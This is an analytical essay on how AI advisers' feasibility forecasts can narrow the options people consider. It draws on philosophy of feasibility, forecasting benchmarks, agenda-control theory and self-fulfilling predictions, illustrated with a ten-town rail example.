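# How AI Feasibility Forecasts Can Remove Options Before People Deliberate

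## What it means to forecast that a plan is feasible

A feasibility forecast is a statement, in words or as a probability, of how likely people are to carry out a plan or how likely the plan is to succeed. Such forecasts come before most large decisions. For example, an engineer judges whether a tunnel will hold at a given site, and a party whip judges whether a bill has the votes. Forecasts help a decision-maker choose between plans, but they often also determine which plans the decision-maker compares. The plans compared make up the option set. It can be much smaller than the range of things the decision-maker could do, because nobody thought of some possibilities and others were dropped as soon as a colleague or consultant called them unrealistic.

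Overestimating and underestimating feasibility are both harmful. In *The feasibility issue*, a survey of the philosophical literature, Nicholas Southwood cites the failed Marxist experiments of the twentieth century as political thinking that lost touch with credible assumptions about institutions and human motivation. He also warns that misguided ideas about feasibility can lead people to settle for less than they should and to close a debate too soon. Too much optimism tends to end in a visible failure, but when people wrongly drop a good plan, there is no outcome to investigate.

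### Who asks AI for forecasts, and how accurate the answers are

AI systems now produce forecasts of this kind on request. Scott Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) describes the usual product as a general model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, inside a program that guides it through lengthy research. Alexander's trial question was about a real plan, a project by Silicon Valley philanthropists to end respiratory infections such as the common cold. According to his *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), several firms, including FutureSearch, Preseen and Mantic, also forecast what would happen if some condition held. A city could ask, for instance, how a cut in police funding would affect crime.

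Legislators also have reason to ask, since they face more proposals than they have time to study. Lucau and Voicu (2026), in *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?*, gave six commercial language models 15 Romanian legislative proposals and had each model write the likely official justification for each proposal. An AI judge graded the results against the real documents, and the best three models averaged above 4.6 out of 5. All six did well on routine texts, such as bills that carry out a European directive, but produced plausible, unfounded reasons for politically unusual bills. Fifteen bills are a small sample, and explaining a bill is a different task from forecasting its fate. The weakness still matters for feasibility forecasts, because unusual plans are the ones most likely to meet the objection that they could never work.

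AI models have beaten people by a wide margin at picking winners among competing ventures. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, a working draft, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) paired up 30 technology projects that were still raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter and asked models and people which project in each pair would raise more. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, ordered about 79% of the pairs correctly. The best human forecaster, among 346 managers and three trained investors, ordered about 60% correctly.

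ForecastBench, the usual test of general forecasting ability, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with an outstanding record at predicting political and economic events. According to Epoch AI, a research group, scores run from 0 to 100, with 50 for an uninformed guess, and are adjusted for the difficulty of the questions. In *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, the economist Tim Harford (2026) reports scores of 68.9 for the typical superforecaster, 68.8 for the best specialised AI and 62.8 for ordinary people. Language models with no special tuning score just over 61. Harford illustrates the superforecasters' score with a forecaster who gives a 68.9% chance to each event on one list, all of which happen, and 31.1% to each event on another, none of which do, which is far better than guessing but far from certainty. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have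 likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, cautions that the superforecasters answered their questions in 2024, so the match relies on a statistical extrapolation that weakens with time.

A direct contest avoids that difficulty. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, sets a team of its ten best AI bots against a team of ten professional forecasters on identical questions. The bots trailed by about 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. By the summer season the gap had shrunk to 0.26, well within the range of chance, according to Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. Robert de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, who had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters, withdrew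 that judgement in August, when AI agents held five of the top ten places in another Metaculus tournament. (De Neufville works with Preseen, which builds such agents.)

Most questions in these contests are about whether something will happen by a certain date, such as whether OpenAI would file for a stock-market listing before 15 March 2026. Someone choosing between plans needs to know what would happen if they took a particular step, and there is less evidence on how well AI systems can predict that. The Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on such conditional questions in about late 2025 and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The experts whom Alexander consulted in November 2026 expected gradual improvement and thought the systems were still behind the top superforecasters.

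Ordinary forecasting also favors the status quo. The standard prompt that Metaculus gives its own bots includes the advice that "good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo outcome", because the world mostly changes slowly. This is sound advice for winning a tournament. But a plan is usually meant to change the status quo, and an adviser with the same instruction would tend to give low probabilities to the plans that depart furthest from it. Those probabilities might even be accurate as forecasts of what will happen.

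### Three questions in one word

"Is it feasible?" can mean whether a plan is possible at all, how likely it is to happen, or how likely it is to succeed if the relevant people attempt it (its chance if tried). The answers can differ greatly. Southwood borrows the philosopher David Estlund's example of dancing like a chicken in front of your boss. You could certainly do it, and you would almost certainly succeed if you tried, but you will almost certainly never do it. A forecaster who answers "under 1%" has predicted your behavior well but has not shown how difficult the dance is.

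Mere possibility is far too weak a test of feasibility. No law of logic or nature stops one person from settling the Israeli-Palestinian conflict single-handedly or winning ten lotteries in a day, but nobody would call either feasible.

Where a plan cannot come about unless people attempt it, simple arithmetic connects the other two quantities:

P(it happens) = P(people try) × P(it succeeds, given that they try)

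Suppose a plan has a 90% chance of working if tried, but there is only a 10% chance that anyone will try it. Its overall chance of success is 9%. A second plan that is certain to be tried but has only a 9% chance of working gets the same forecast. A decision-maker who sees only "9%" cannot tell whether a plan needs more supporters, like the first, or a better design, like the second.

People also say "infeasible" when they mean "too expensive" or "too painful". Some philosophers defend that usage, but Southwood objects that whether a plan is achievable and whether it would cost too much are separate questions, and that a costly plan may belong on the list of options if every alternative costs more. In a study by Southwood and Matthew Lindauer, people were reluctant to call very costly plans feasible, but stating the costs openly could remove that reluctance. An honest answer about feasibility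 is therefore more likely if an adviser reports cost separately.

### Degrees of feasibility

If the word has to guide a choice, should it work as a pass-or-fail test or as a scale? The philosopher Holly Lawford-Smith, in *Understanding Political Feasibility*, sets out both. In the yes-or-no version, an outcome O is feasible if some agent has at least one action A that gives it any chance at all:

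O is feasible if and only if there is an action A such that P(O | A) > 0

Only hard constraints can make an outcome fail this test. These include logic and the laws of nature, which always apply, and temporary constraints such as the absolute limit of a budget or of the available workforce.

Lawford-Smith thinks the test is of little use in politics. A strict version would throw out very good outcomes that people might have achieved, so the test has to be lenient, and a lenient test excludes hardly anything that anyone seriously proposes. The alternative is to measure feasibility by degrees, as the probability of the outcome given the best action open to the agent:

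degree of feasibility of O = P(O | best available action)

A vineyard whose grapes must be picked before they rot illustrates the difference between the yes-or-no test and the scale. If a fruit-pickers' union is free to do the work, success is close to certain. If there is one picker for the whole vineyard, success is close to impossible, but a cautious forecaster might hesitate to put the probability at exactly zero. The yes-or-no test would then count both cases as feasible, whereas the scale would rank the first far higher. Outcomes move up or down the scale because of soft constraints, which make success less likely without ruling it out, such as the existing economy, entrenched institutions and the culture of the people a reform would affect.

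On Lawford-Smith's account, a plan's degree of feasibility is weighed against the value of its success. A plan with a low chance may still deserve pursuit if its success would be good enough, and a plan that would change little may need a high chance to be worth pursuing. Only an outcome with no chance at all is ruled out automatically. Effort does not directly affect how feasible a plan is. A man could put on his wife's favourite opera to save their marriage, and the production would be feasible even though it took all his time and money. Betting all one's money on black at the casino is easy, but the bet is slightly less likely than not to double the money.

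On this account, feasibility also depends on who is acting. Other people's motivation counts as a soft constraint because it is part of the agent's circumstances. The agent's own motivation does not count, since otherwise anyone could escape an obligation by being unwilling to meet it. It is therefore highly feasible for Kim Jong-un to let North Koreans leave the country, but not very feasible for Australia to take them in as immigrants, even though both depend on Kim's decision. If a forecast does not name the agent, readers cannot tell whose motivation it treats as a constraint.

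A feasibility forecast also means little without a date. Someone who speaks no Portuguese cannot speak it today, but can enrol in a class today and learn it. Unregistered voters cannot vote this morning, but it would be odd to call their voting infeasible if registering takes one online form. Lawford-Smith makes a similar point about soft constraints, which people can weaken over years until they no longer constrain anything. But she does not want to call worldwide carbon neutrality feasible merely because every country could take steps now that would lead to it if all the others did the same. Still, "not with this budget" and "not before the next election" are much weaker findings than "not feasible", and they can help people decide what to work on first.

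### Fixing the options or weighing them

Southwood offers a rival account, based on how people use the word "feasible". In *Feasibility as deliberation-worthiness*, he argues that the function of feasibility claims is to determine which actions are worth deliberating about. People then weigh the reasons for and against those actions. Someone recovering from a surfing accident, for example, might weigh the enjoyment of surfing again against the danger. The feasibility of surfing again isn't a reason for or against it, and only means that there is a decision to make. If surfing again is infeasible, even a decision *not* to surf is out of place, because there is nothing to decide.

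Southwood compares this with the jurisdiction of a state. Australia can make a valid law about moped licences in Australia even if the law is unwise, but it cannot make a valid law about skateboard helmets in New Zealand, however wise. Similarly, whether an action is within reach of someone's deliberation depends on whether their decision could settle what happens. Hitting a bullseye a hundred times in a row while blindfolded is beyond reach because it could happen only by a fluke, and no decision would have brought it about in the required sense.

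The account does not rule out an option just because it is unlikely to happen. Southwood will almost certainly never read the complete works of the novelist Alain Robbe-Grillet, having heard that they are dull, but he could read them, so doing so remains an option, though a poor one. The chance of success if someone tries is a better test, but Southwood thinks it fails too. He gives the example of a concert pianist with a pathological aversion to the tune Chopsticks. She would succeed if she tried to play it, but she cannot bring herself to try, so there is no point in her deliberating about it. Similarly, a group may disagree so deeply that it has no prospect of reaching a joint decision. Extending the argument to groups needs care, because people have to forecast whether a disagreement is intractable, and they may be wrong.

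Southwood holds that the facts determine what is worth deliberating about, whatever anyone believes. In practice, people have to rely on their beliefs, and a footnote in the article warns that when they wrongly judge a plan infeasible, they stop deliberating about it, so the error escapes scrutiny and is especially likely to last. Whoever judges a plan infeasible therefore decides what others deliberate about, if they accept the judgment. The judgment can also seem neutral, because a progressive and a conservative who will never agree on the merits of an immigration policy can still agree on whether it is feasible. This is part of what makes the concept of feasibility useful, but it also means that a forecaster can remove the policy from discussion without arguing against it.

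Brian Carey (2025), in *A Multifunctional Account of Political Feasibility*, replies that this is one use of the concept among several. People go on talking about feasibility after they have drawn up the list. They call one plan more feasible than another and treat that as a reason to prefer it, which makes little sense if the word only governs admission. Carey identifies further uses:

- **Prediction.** Campaigners against the death penalty may have good evidence that voters will respond to its cost and ignore appeals to human dignity. They would be irresponsible to plan as if this made no difference. What they need is the actual probability of success, including the probability that other people do their part.
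- **Blame.** Those same voters could have responded to the appeal to dignity. To hold them responsible, one asks about their chance of success if they had tried, and leaves their unwillingness out.
- **Comparison.** To call a proposal feasible may mean that it resembles something that has already worked elsewhere.

Carey's account is the more convincing description of how people talk. It also explains why a single number causes trouble, since planning a campaign requires a different figure from judging the people who refused to help. Carey acknowledges that pessimistic forecasts can steer people towards worse outcomes than they might have had, and that the path they take may then permanently rule out the better ones. Unprecedented plans are especially vulnerable because no earlier success shows that they can work.

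Despite this reply, Southwood's concern still applies when an adviser drops every option whose probability falls below a cut-off. Carey's description of a forecast as one consideration among others fits only the options above the cut-off. The adviser excludes the rest from discussion on the forecast alone. Southwood allows that feasibility may require some minimum chance of success if a plan is tried, and that this minimum may vary with what is at stake. A fixed cut-off does not vary with the stakes, and it applies to the probability that a plan will happen, which also depends on whether anyone tries it.

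### Ten towns and a rail line

Suppose ten towns may each commit money to a shared rail line. If at least six commit, the railway company builds the line with probability 90%. If fewer commit, the probability is 5%, since a national government might still step in. The towns are numbered 1 to 10, and all see the same published forecast of whether the company will build the line. Town *i* commits only if that forecast is at least *i*/10, so town 1 needs 10%, town 6 needs 60%, and town 10 needs 100%. The forecast can therefore affect whether the line is built.

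The line is clearly possible. If trying means that at least six towns commit, its chance of success when tried is 0.90. How likely it is to happen depends on how many towns commit.

The answer also depends on the agent, as Lawford-Smith would expect. A joint authority that could commit all ten towns would have a 0.90 chance of success. A single council can't control what the other nine do. If exactly five others commit, adding its own money raises the chance from 0.05 to 0.90. If four or fewer commit, the chance stays at 0.05 whatever the council decides, and if six or more commit, it is already 0.90.

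One of these councils is comparing rail with two projects it could carry out alone. It counts failure as worth 0, so it values each project by multiplying what success would be worth by the probability of success.

| Option | Worth if it succeeds | Probability of success | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rail line, at least six towns commit | 100 | 0.90 | 90 |
| Rail line, fewer than six commit | 100 | 0.05 | 5 |
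| Bus lanes | 50 | 0.80 | 40 |
| Wider road | 30 | 0.95 | 28.5 |

Rail is the best of the three options if its probability is above 40% and the worst if it is below 28.5%. The council starts by asking an AI adviser for a list of realistic options, and the adviser drops anything with a probability below 20%. If the adviser puts rail at 5%, the council receives a list with only bus lanes and a wider road, and chooses the bus lanes.

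## Finding where options drop out

The council in the rail example received a list of two projects, with no sign that the adviser had removed a third. An adviser can lose an option in at least five ways. It may fail to generate the option, mistake it for something else, drop it for falling below a cut-off, rank it so low that nobody reads that far, or list it but label it "unrealistic". Each failure leaves different evidence, so an auditor has to look in a different place for each.

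### Options the adviser never thinks of

Suppose the council had asked only how to improve transport in the town. An adviser that considers only what one council can do might suggest bus lanes and a wider road, but not a rail line that ten towns would pay for together. Neither its answer nor its working notes would mention rail. To notice the gap, someone has to compare the answer with a list from another source, preferably one that councillors and residents wrote before they consulted the adviser. It also helps to ask the same question many times, in different words and on behalf of different people, such as a commuter or a neighbouring mayor. If rail appears in one answer out of twenty, the adviser can produce the option, and a better question may bring it out more often.

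Azzopardi and Moshfeghi (2025), in *POW*, looked for gaps of this kind in the political views that language models will express. They borrowed the idea of the Overton window, the range of opinions a society regards as acceptable at a given time. They used the 62 statements of the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire that places people on one axis from economic left to right and another from authoritarian to libertarian. Each of 27 models from eight providers wrote short essays on the statements, with no assigned role and in eight extreme roles, such as an authoritarian on the economic left. GPT-3.5 Turbo then rated how strongly each essay agreed with its statement, and its ratings matched the researchers' judgments about 90% of the time on a sample of 248 essays. The positions a model reached across all the roles defined its window.

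The windows ranged from 0.3% of the possible space for Claude 2.1 to 67.5% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, and 19 of the 27 models covered less than half. Most models would not or could not argue for authoritarian positions, or for positions that were economically right-wing and socially liberal. Newer models often had wider windows, though DeepSeek-R1 covered only 1.3%. Meta's grew from 1.7% for Llama 2 to 50.6% for Llama 4, and OpenAI's from 23.6% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 62.5% for GPT-5 mini. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. A model that refuses to argue for a policy might still include it in a list of options or describe it fairly. For an auditor, the overlap between the models' gaps matters more than the size of any one window, because a second model is a poor check on the first if both omit the same things.

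### Options the adviser misreads

An adviser can also misread an option it was given. It might take "shared rail line" to mean a plan for the town to build a railway by itself. The usual signs are a description with the wrong cost, owner or date, or a recommendation that was not among the choices. An auditor can check for this by asking the adviser to restate each option before judging it.

When the adviser's reasoning is out of reach, its recommendations still contain some information. Kops and Tsakas (2026), in *Choice via AI*, worked out exactly how much. In their model, a user offers a menu S. The adviser perceives it as I(S), which may leave out items on the menu and include others that were never on it. The adviser then recommends whatever it ranks highest in I(S). The user sees the menu and the recommendation, but neither the perceived menu nor the ranking. The model makes one assumption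 about perception, which is that adding options to a menu never makes the adviser lose sight of anything it perceived before:

if S ⊆ T, then I(S) ⊆ I(T)

Suppose the council offers rail and a wider road, and the adviser recommends rail. It must have perceived rail, so by the assumption it will still perceive rail when the council adds bus lanes to the menu. If it now recommends bus lanes, the council can conclude that it considered rail and ranked bus lanes higher. But if the adviser never recommends rail from any menu, and answers "bus lanes" even when rail is the only item, the council can't tell whether it overlooked rail or ranked it low. Kops and Tsakas prove that the recommendations support only inferences like the first, and chains of them. They also give a test of whether the model fits. If the recommendations imply that the adviser ranks bus lanes above rail, rail above the road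 and the road above bus lanes, no fixed ranking could have produced them under the assumption.

An adviser that passes the test and has given good advice on every menu so far may still rank the options differently from the user, because several rankings may fit the same recommendations. Kops and Tsakas show that under a stricter assumption, the user can work out both what the adviser perceives and how it ranks the options. The assumption is that one perceived menu contains another only when the real menus do. The user can learn what the adviser takes each option for by asking about it alone, and can learn the ranking by comparing what the adviser recommends from a menu before and after adding more options. Even then, the advice may be perfectly consistent but useless. Suppose an adviser mistakes rail for bus lanes, bus lanes for the road and the road for rail, and ranks rail first and the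 road last. Offered bus lanes and the road, it perceives the road and rail, so it recommends rail, which is not on the menu.

An outside auditor can therefore submit each option alone, then in small groups, then in the full list, and see where it disappears. Kops and Tsakas assume a single recommendation for each menu, but a language model's answers can vary between runs, so the auditor should repeat each question.

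### Options that fall below a cut-off

In the ten-town example, rail disappeared because the adviser gave it a 5% chance and dropped every option below 20%. If the adviser keeps its working list, this is the easiest loss to find, since the record contains the option, its probability and the cut-off. An auditor can compare the list before and after the cut and check what each probability measured. The 5% for rail holds only if fewer than six towns commit. If the adviser kept no record, the auditor can run the request again and ask for every option with its probability and no cut-off. If rail then appears at 5%, the cut-off probably removed it the first time.

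AI agents that search on a user's behalf can drop options without any stated cut-off, by investigating a few and ignoring the rest. In *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), AI agents shopped for customers in a simulated market where other agents represented the businesses. The customers wanted particular dishes or building work, along with features such as outdoor seating, and a purchase counted as a success only if it met every requirement. The shopping agents could search, ask questions and accept offers. The researchers varied the number of businesses each search returned from three to a hundred, and most models contacted only a small fraction of them however many there were. The exception was Gemini 2.5 Flash, which contacted all of them.

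In a market of 100 customers and 300 restaurants, increasing the number of search results from three to a hundred reduced consumer welfare (the value of what customers obtained minus what they paid) by 4.3% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Gemini's thoroughness did not improve its results. Bansal and colleagues suspect that the extra results confused some models, which then contacted fewer of the suitable businesses. If so, these agents violate the one assumption Kops and Tsakas make, because they can miss an option on a longer menu that they would notice on a shorter one. An adviser that recognises rail on a list of three may miss it on a list of a hundred, so an auditor has to test it on lists as long as those it will be given in use.

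### Options that come too low or too late

A low-ranked option is still visible, but its position may affect the choice. An auditor can test this by shuffling the list and checking whether the choice changes. Bansal and colleagues ran this test with three identical businesses. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each position about equally often. Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model, chose the third-listed restaurant 57.1% of the time and the third-listed contractor 66.7% of the time.

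The order in which offers arrived mattered far more. Every model tested favored the first offer it received, at rates from 60% to 100%. In some conditions, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always took the first offer without waiting to compare it with another. Even the least biased result, GPT-4.1 hiring contractors, was 60% for the first offer against 13.3% for the third. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and later ones may favor the first offer less. This bias could harm a plan like the rail line, because a bus company might send a council's agent a quote the same day, while nine neighbouring councils would each need to hold a meeting.

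People seem less sensitive to order, at least when they browse for themselves. In *The Basic B**** Effect*, Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025) had 348 people pick 10 to 15 items from a catalogue of 150 films, books or podcasts. Some participants saw the catalogue sorted by ChatGPT, and others saw it in random order. The sorting made almost no difference to how unusual or varied their choices were. Order may matter more to someone picking a single plan from a long report, who may read less patiently than someone picking a dozen films.

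Agents chose differently from people. A generic ChatGPT agent, given the same catalogue but no information about the person, picked much more popular items than people did, by 2.2 standard deviations. A personalised agent, given a summary of the person's ChatGPT history, made choices 0.74 standard deviations less mainstream than the person's own. But its choices were less varied than the generic agent's when the researchers compared both with random picks from the catalogue.

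An earlier part of the study found the same trade-off on a smaller scale, using 1,000 American Facebook users. GPT-4o repeatedly chose between two pages that a user already followed, and the researchers compared its choices with random picks from the same pairs. The generic agent moved the selection towards popular pages by 0.21 standard deviations and the personalised agent by only 0.08, but the personalised agent narrowed the range of topics more, by 0.31 against 0.21. The generic agent slightly increased diversity on a second measure, the variety of personalities among the pages' followers. Choosing entertainment is very different from choosing policy, but the results suggest that telling an adviser more about the user will not necessarily widen the list of options. For example, an adviser told about a town's long history of bus schemes might suggest more bus schemes.

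### Options the adviser calls unrealistic

A text search will find every "unrealistic" and "not viable" in the adviser's answers, but interpreting these labels is harder. An auditor should ask whether a label means that the plan is impossible, unlikely to happen, or unlikely to succeed if people try it, and who would have to act and by when. To measure the label's effect, the auditor can show the plan to two groups, one with the label and one without, and count how many people in each go on to weigh the plan's merits.

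Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, argues that AI systems shape people's sense of what is possible well before they compare options. When a school or welfare agency uses AI to assess people, it turns need into a predicted cost and merit into a score. People then see their futures through official descriptions of what is "realistic, responsible, risky, or worth attempting". Ji adapts the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit's distinction between opting, in which a person confronts a life-changing decision as their own, and drifting, in which they arrive at a new life through small steps and inertia. Someone who accepts the top career on a ranked list may appear to have opted when they have drifted. Ji gives the example of a student who chooses computer science because AI seems to make the degree valuable, while AI is also automating the simpler programming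 work that new graduates used to do.

Ji's argument is philosophical and includes no measurements. It applies best to decisions such as choosing a career, where people are still finding out what they want, and less well to decisions such as a council's choice between projects it has already valued. Ji argues that the illusion can arise even when people have plenty of options, so an audit that only counts options could miss it, for example when an adviser offers twenty careers that all rest on one idea of success.

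### Why control of the list is power

Political scientists have long known that a missing option matters because the person choosing does not fully control the final choice. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) examines bodies, such as school boards, that alone may propose a budget. Voters can only accept or reject the proposal, and if they reject it, the budget reverts to a level fixed by law.

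Suppose that level, the status quo, is 20. The median voter, who has half the electorate on either side, wants 50, and the proposer wants 90. Every voter prefers whichever budget is closer to their ideal, whether it is above or below. The median voter is therefore indifferent between 20, which is 30 points too low, and 80, which is 30 points too high. Romer and Rosenthal assume that an indifferent voter votes yes. Everyone whose ideal is above 50 also prefers 80 to 20, so a proposal of 80 passes, while a proposal of 81 would fail.

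If the list were open, anyone could propose 50, and 50 would beat any other figure in a straight vote. The median voter would side with everyone who wants less against a higher figure, and with everyone who wants more against a lower one. Whoever controls the list can therefore move the budget from 50 to 80, even though the voters are free to refuse. The median voter ends up no better off than under the status quo.

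The proposer has more power when refusal would leave voters worse off. If the status quo were 40, the highest budget that could pass would be 60. If it were 10, the proposer could get the full 90. Romer and Rosenthal conclude that voters may do better by letting an agency raise some tax without their approval, because this gives them a better fallback if they reject its proposal. They proposed, but had not yet run, a test in Oregon, where the law tied each school district's fallback budget to its spending in 1916. If they were right, districts with a low 1916 base would spend more than similar districts with a high one.

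An AI adviser often forecasts what will happen if the user does nothing, even though it does not set the status quo. If it convinces the median voter that rejecting a proposal would leave a budget of 10, when the budget would actually be 20, a proposal of 90 will pass. An auditor should check the forecast for doing nothing as carefully as the forecasts for the plans.

### When an adviser has the same power

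The comparison with a school board is flawed because an adviser has no right to close the list, and the council can still add rail. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, explain why the right to add options may matter little. They distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A boss can overrule a subordinate at any time. But if their interests are not too far apart, a boss who knows little about the alternatives does better to approve the subordinate's proposal than to risk picking something worse.

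In their model, the boss learns the value of every possible project with probability *p* and otherwise learns nothing. The subordinate does the same with probability *q*. The boss's favorite project is worth B to the boss, and the subordinate's favorite is worth a fraction α of that on average. An informed boss picks their own favorite, and an uninformed boss approves whatever an informed subordinate suggests. Before counting the effort of becoming informed, the boss can expect

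pB + (1 − p)qαB

With B = 100, q = 0.9 and α = 0.6, a boss who is informed 20% of the time has an expected value of 63.2, and the subordinate's suggestion decides the outcome 72% of the time. If the boss is informed 80% of the time, the expected value rises to 90.8 and the subordinate's suggestion decides only 18% of the time. The boss has the same formal rights in both cases. Aghion and Tirole show that bosses lose real authority when they have too much to supervise or too little time. They also lose it when they share the job with other bosses, because each boss then gains less from checking.

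All this also applies to a busy council with an AI adviser, but the council is worse off in one respect. The informed boss in the model knows about every possible project, including those the subordinate didn't mention. Expertise about the listed options can help councillors spot a bad recommendation, but it does little to help them notice a missing option. A councillor could know more than the adviser about the bus lanes and the wider road and still not know that rail was left out.

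An easy way to add options would protect people, but Romer and Rosenthal's voters have no way to add any. Suppose instead that the median voter, whose ideal budget is 50, could put 50 on the ballot with an effort they dislike as much as being 10 points from that ideal. They would make the effort to avoid 80, which is 30 points away, but not to avoid 60, so the proposer's limit falls from 80 to 60. Most users of AI need little effort, because they can ask another question or another adviser within a minute, but they first have to suspect that something is missing. Research on voting suggests that this suspicion matters. *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes* reports that earlier theory gave whoever sets the agenda almost dictatorial influence over people who simply vote for what they prefer at each stage, and much less over people who think ahead. The article itself finds that the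 agenda still matters a good deal with strategic voters when all the kinds of agenda that legislatures commonly use are included.

An adviser therefore has the most control over the list of options when its user is uninformed, short of time and dependent on it alone. It has little control when the user already had rail in mind, has a week to decide, or also consults a railway engineer. Ji's concern about inequality fits this pattern, since someone without good contacts may have only the adviser's recommendation to go on, while someone with them hears it as one opinion among many.

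In *Decisions and Nondecisions*, Bachrach and Baratz (1963) criticised other political scientists for studying power only where people openly made decisions. They drew attention to nondecision-making, which keeps decisions to "safe" issues by manipulating a community's values, myths and procedures. An audit that examines only an AI adviser's recommendations repeats the mistake they criticised. But they also held that one party has power over another only if their wishes conflict and the second gives way for fear of a penalty. An AI adviser normally threatens nobody, so removing options through its forecasts would not normally count as power under their definition.

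Their idea of authority fits better. People accept an instruction as authoritative when they believe that someone could give good reasons for it, whether or not anyone does. If a police officer asks to come in, you probably open the door because you assume there is a reason. If there is none, the authority was false. A council that drops rail because an adviser called it unrealistic makes the same assumption, which it can test by asking for the reasons. It should check those reasons independently, since the models used to explain Romanian bills produced plausible but unfounded reasons for the unusual bills.

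Bachrach and Baratz also warn against measuring control by how often people do as they are told. If a president sends Congress only bills that it is likely to pass, all of them may become law, but this would not prove that the president has power over Congress. Similarly, an adviser that has learned to suggest what its users already favor will have a high acceptance rate but little influence. An adviser has influence if users choose differently when it gives them a different list of options.

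*Nondecisions and Power (1975)* objects that Bachrach and Baratz fail to distinguish covert control by particular people from a bias built into the whole system. An auditor needs to separate the two. If a bus manufacturer has paid for an adviser that leaves out rail, the evidence will be in contracts and in the adviser's instructions. If the adviser leaves out rail because its training data contains few examples of small towns that built a railway together, nobody intended the omission, and only comparing lists of options will reveal it. The second kind of bias is also harder for the towns to correct among themselves, because if all ten councils consult the same adviser, none has a neighbour whose list includes rail.

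## Checking whether the forecast will change the outcome

If all ten councils read that the rail line has a 5% chance, none will commit money, and its chance will be 5%. An auditor who checks only the adviser's accuracy will find nothing wrong. Yet a published forecast of 90% would have been just as accurate, and the towns would probably have got their railway. Before relying on a forecast, a user therefore needs to know whether publishing it will change the outcome.

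### How a forecast changes what it predicts

A performative forecast changes the probability of the event it predicts. Some performative forecasts are self-fulfilling, which means they make themselves accurate. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes a bank whose model rates a loan applicant as likely to default. The bank therefore charges a higher interest rate, which makes the loan harder to repay, and the applicant defaults. Other performative forecasts are self-defeating, which means they make themselves inaccurate. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) describes a traffic service that predicts a road will be quiet, which leads drivers to switch to that road and fill it up.

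Let p be the probability that an adviser publishes, and let f(p) be the true probability of the event once people have read p and reacted to it. For tomorrow's rain, f(p) is the same whatever the forecaster publishes. A forecast is self-consistent if it is still accurate after people have reacted:

f(p) = p

Mathematicians call such a value a fixed point. In the rail example, at least six towns commit once the forecast reaches 60%, so

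f(p) = 0.05 if p < 0.60
f(p) = 0.90 if p ≥ 0.60

| Published forecast | Towns that commit | True probability |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 5% |
| 30% | 3 | 5% |
| 59% | 5 | 5% |
| 60% | 6 | 90% |
| 90% | 9 | 90% |
| 100% | 10 | 90% |

Only the 5% and 90% forecasts are self-consistent. The forecast affects the outcome only by changing the towns' willingness to commit, since the chance of success if they try is 0.90 in every row. This is one reason to ask for conditional forecasts, which give a separate figure for each action people might take.

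The adviser cannot use accuracy to choose between forecasts of 5% and 90%. Suppose it served a hundred such groups of towns. If it published 5% each time, about five groups would get their line, and if it published 90%, about ninety would. Both records would be accurate, and the 5% forecasts would even score better under common scoring rules. But if the adviser drops rail at 5%, the council loses 50 points by settling for bus lanes, worth 40, instead of rail, worth 90. Later events won't reveal this loss, because the company will most likely not build the line, as the adviser predicted.

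### Morgenstern's doubt and the replies of 1954

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern, later a founder of game theory, argued that accurate public forecasts of the economy were impossible. Walter Friedman recounts in *Fortune Tellers* (2014) that Morgenstern had spent time at Harvard, where a forecasting service was looking for regular patterns in business activity. Morgenstern thought the economy was too complex for that approach. He also wrote that any widely accepted forecast "itself sets up reactions which doom it to failure", an objection that would apply even to a simple economy.

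Morgenstern compared the problem to Professor Moriarty's pursuit of Sherlock Holmes. If Holmes plans to take the train to Dover, Moriarty will go there to catch him. Holmes can foresee this and get off early, but Moriarty can foresee that too, and the guessing never ends. Morgenstern believed that having more people involved made the problem worse. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note that he also saw that a forecaster with a monopoly affects events more than one with competitors.

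Two replies appeared in 1954, one by Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani on prices and one by Herbert Simon on election forecasts. Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished private forecasts, which don't affect events, from public ones, which may. They asked whether some public forecast could come true even if it changed what happened. Both papers showed that such a forecast must exist if f is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the true value jump.

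The proof can be drawn in a square, with the published forecast along the bottom, the true probability up the side, and a diagonal where the two are equal. The curve f starts on the left edge, where it cannot be below the diagonal, and ends on the right edge, where it cannot be above it. Because f is continuous, it must touch the diagonal somewhere, and the forecast is accurate wherever it does. For forecasts of several quantities at once, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem gives the same result.

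The theorem refutes Morgenstern's claim that reactions must always defeat a forecast. But it does not show which forecast is accurate, whether there is only one, or whether its consequences are good. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) points out that to find an accurate forecast, the forecaster needs to know the whole function f, which depends on how far people believe the forecast.

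In the rail example, which forecasts are accurate depends on how much the towns believe what is published. Suppose they already expected 5%, and each now averages that figure with the published one. If the published forecast is 90%, they believe 47.5%, so only four commit and the true chance is 5%. Even if it is 100%, only five commit. The only accurate forecast left is 5%. An adviser with little credibility may therefore be able to publish only the bad forecast truthfully.

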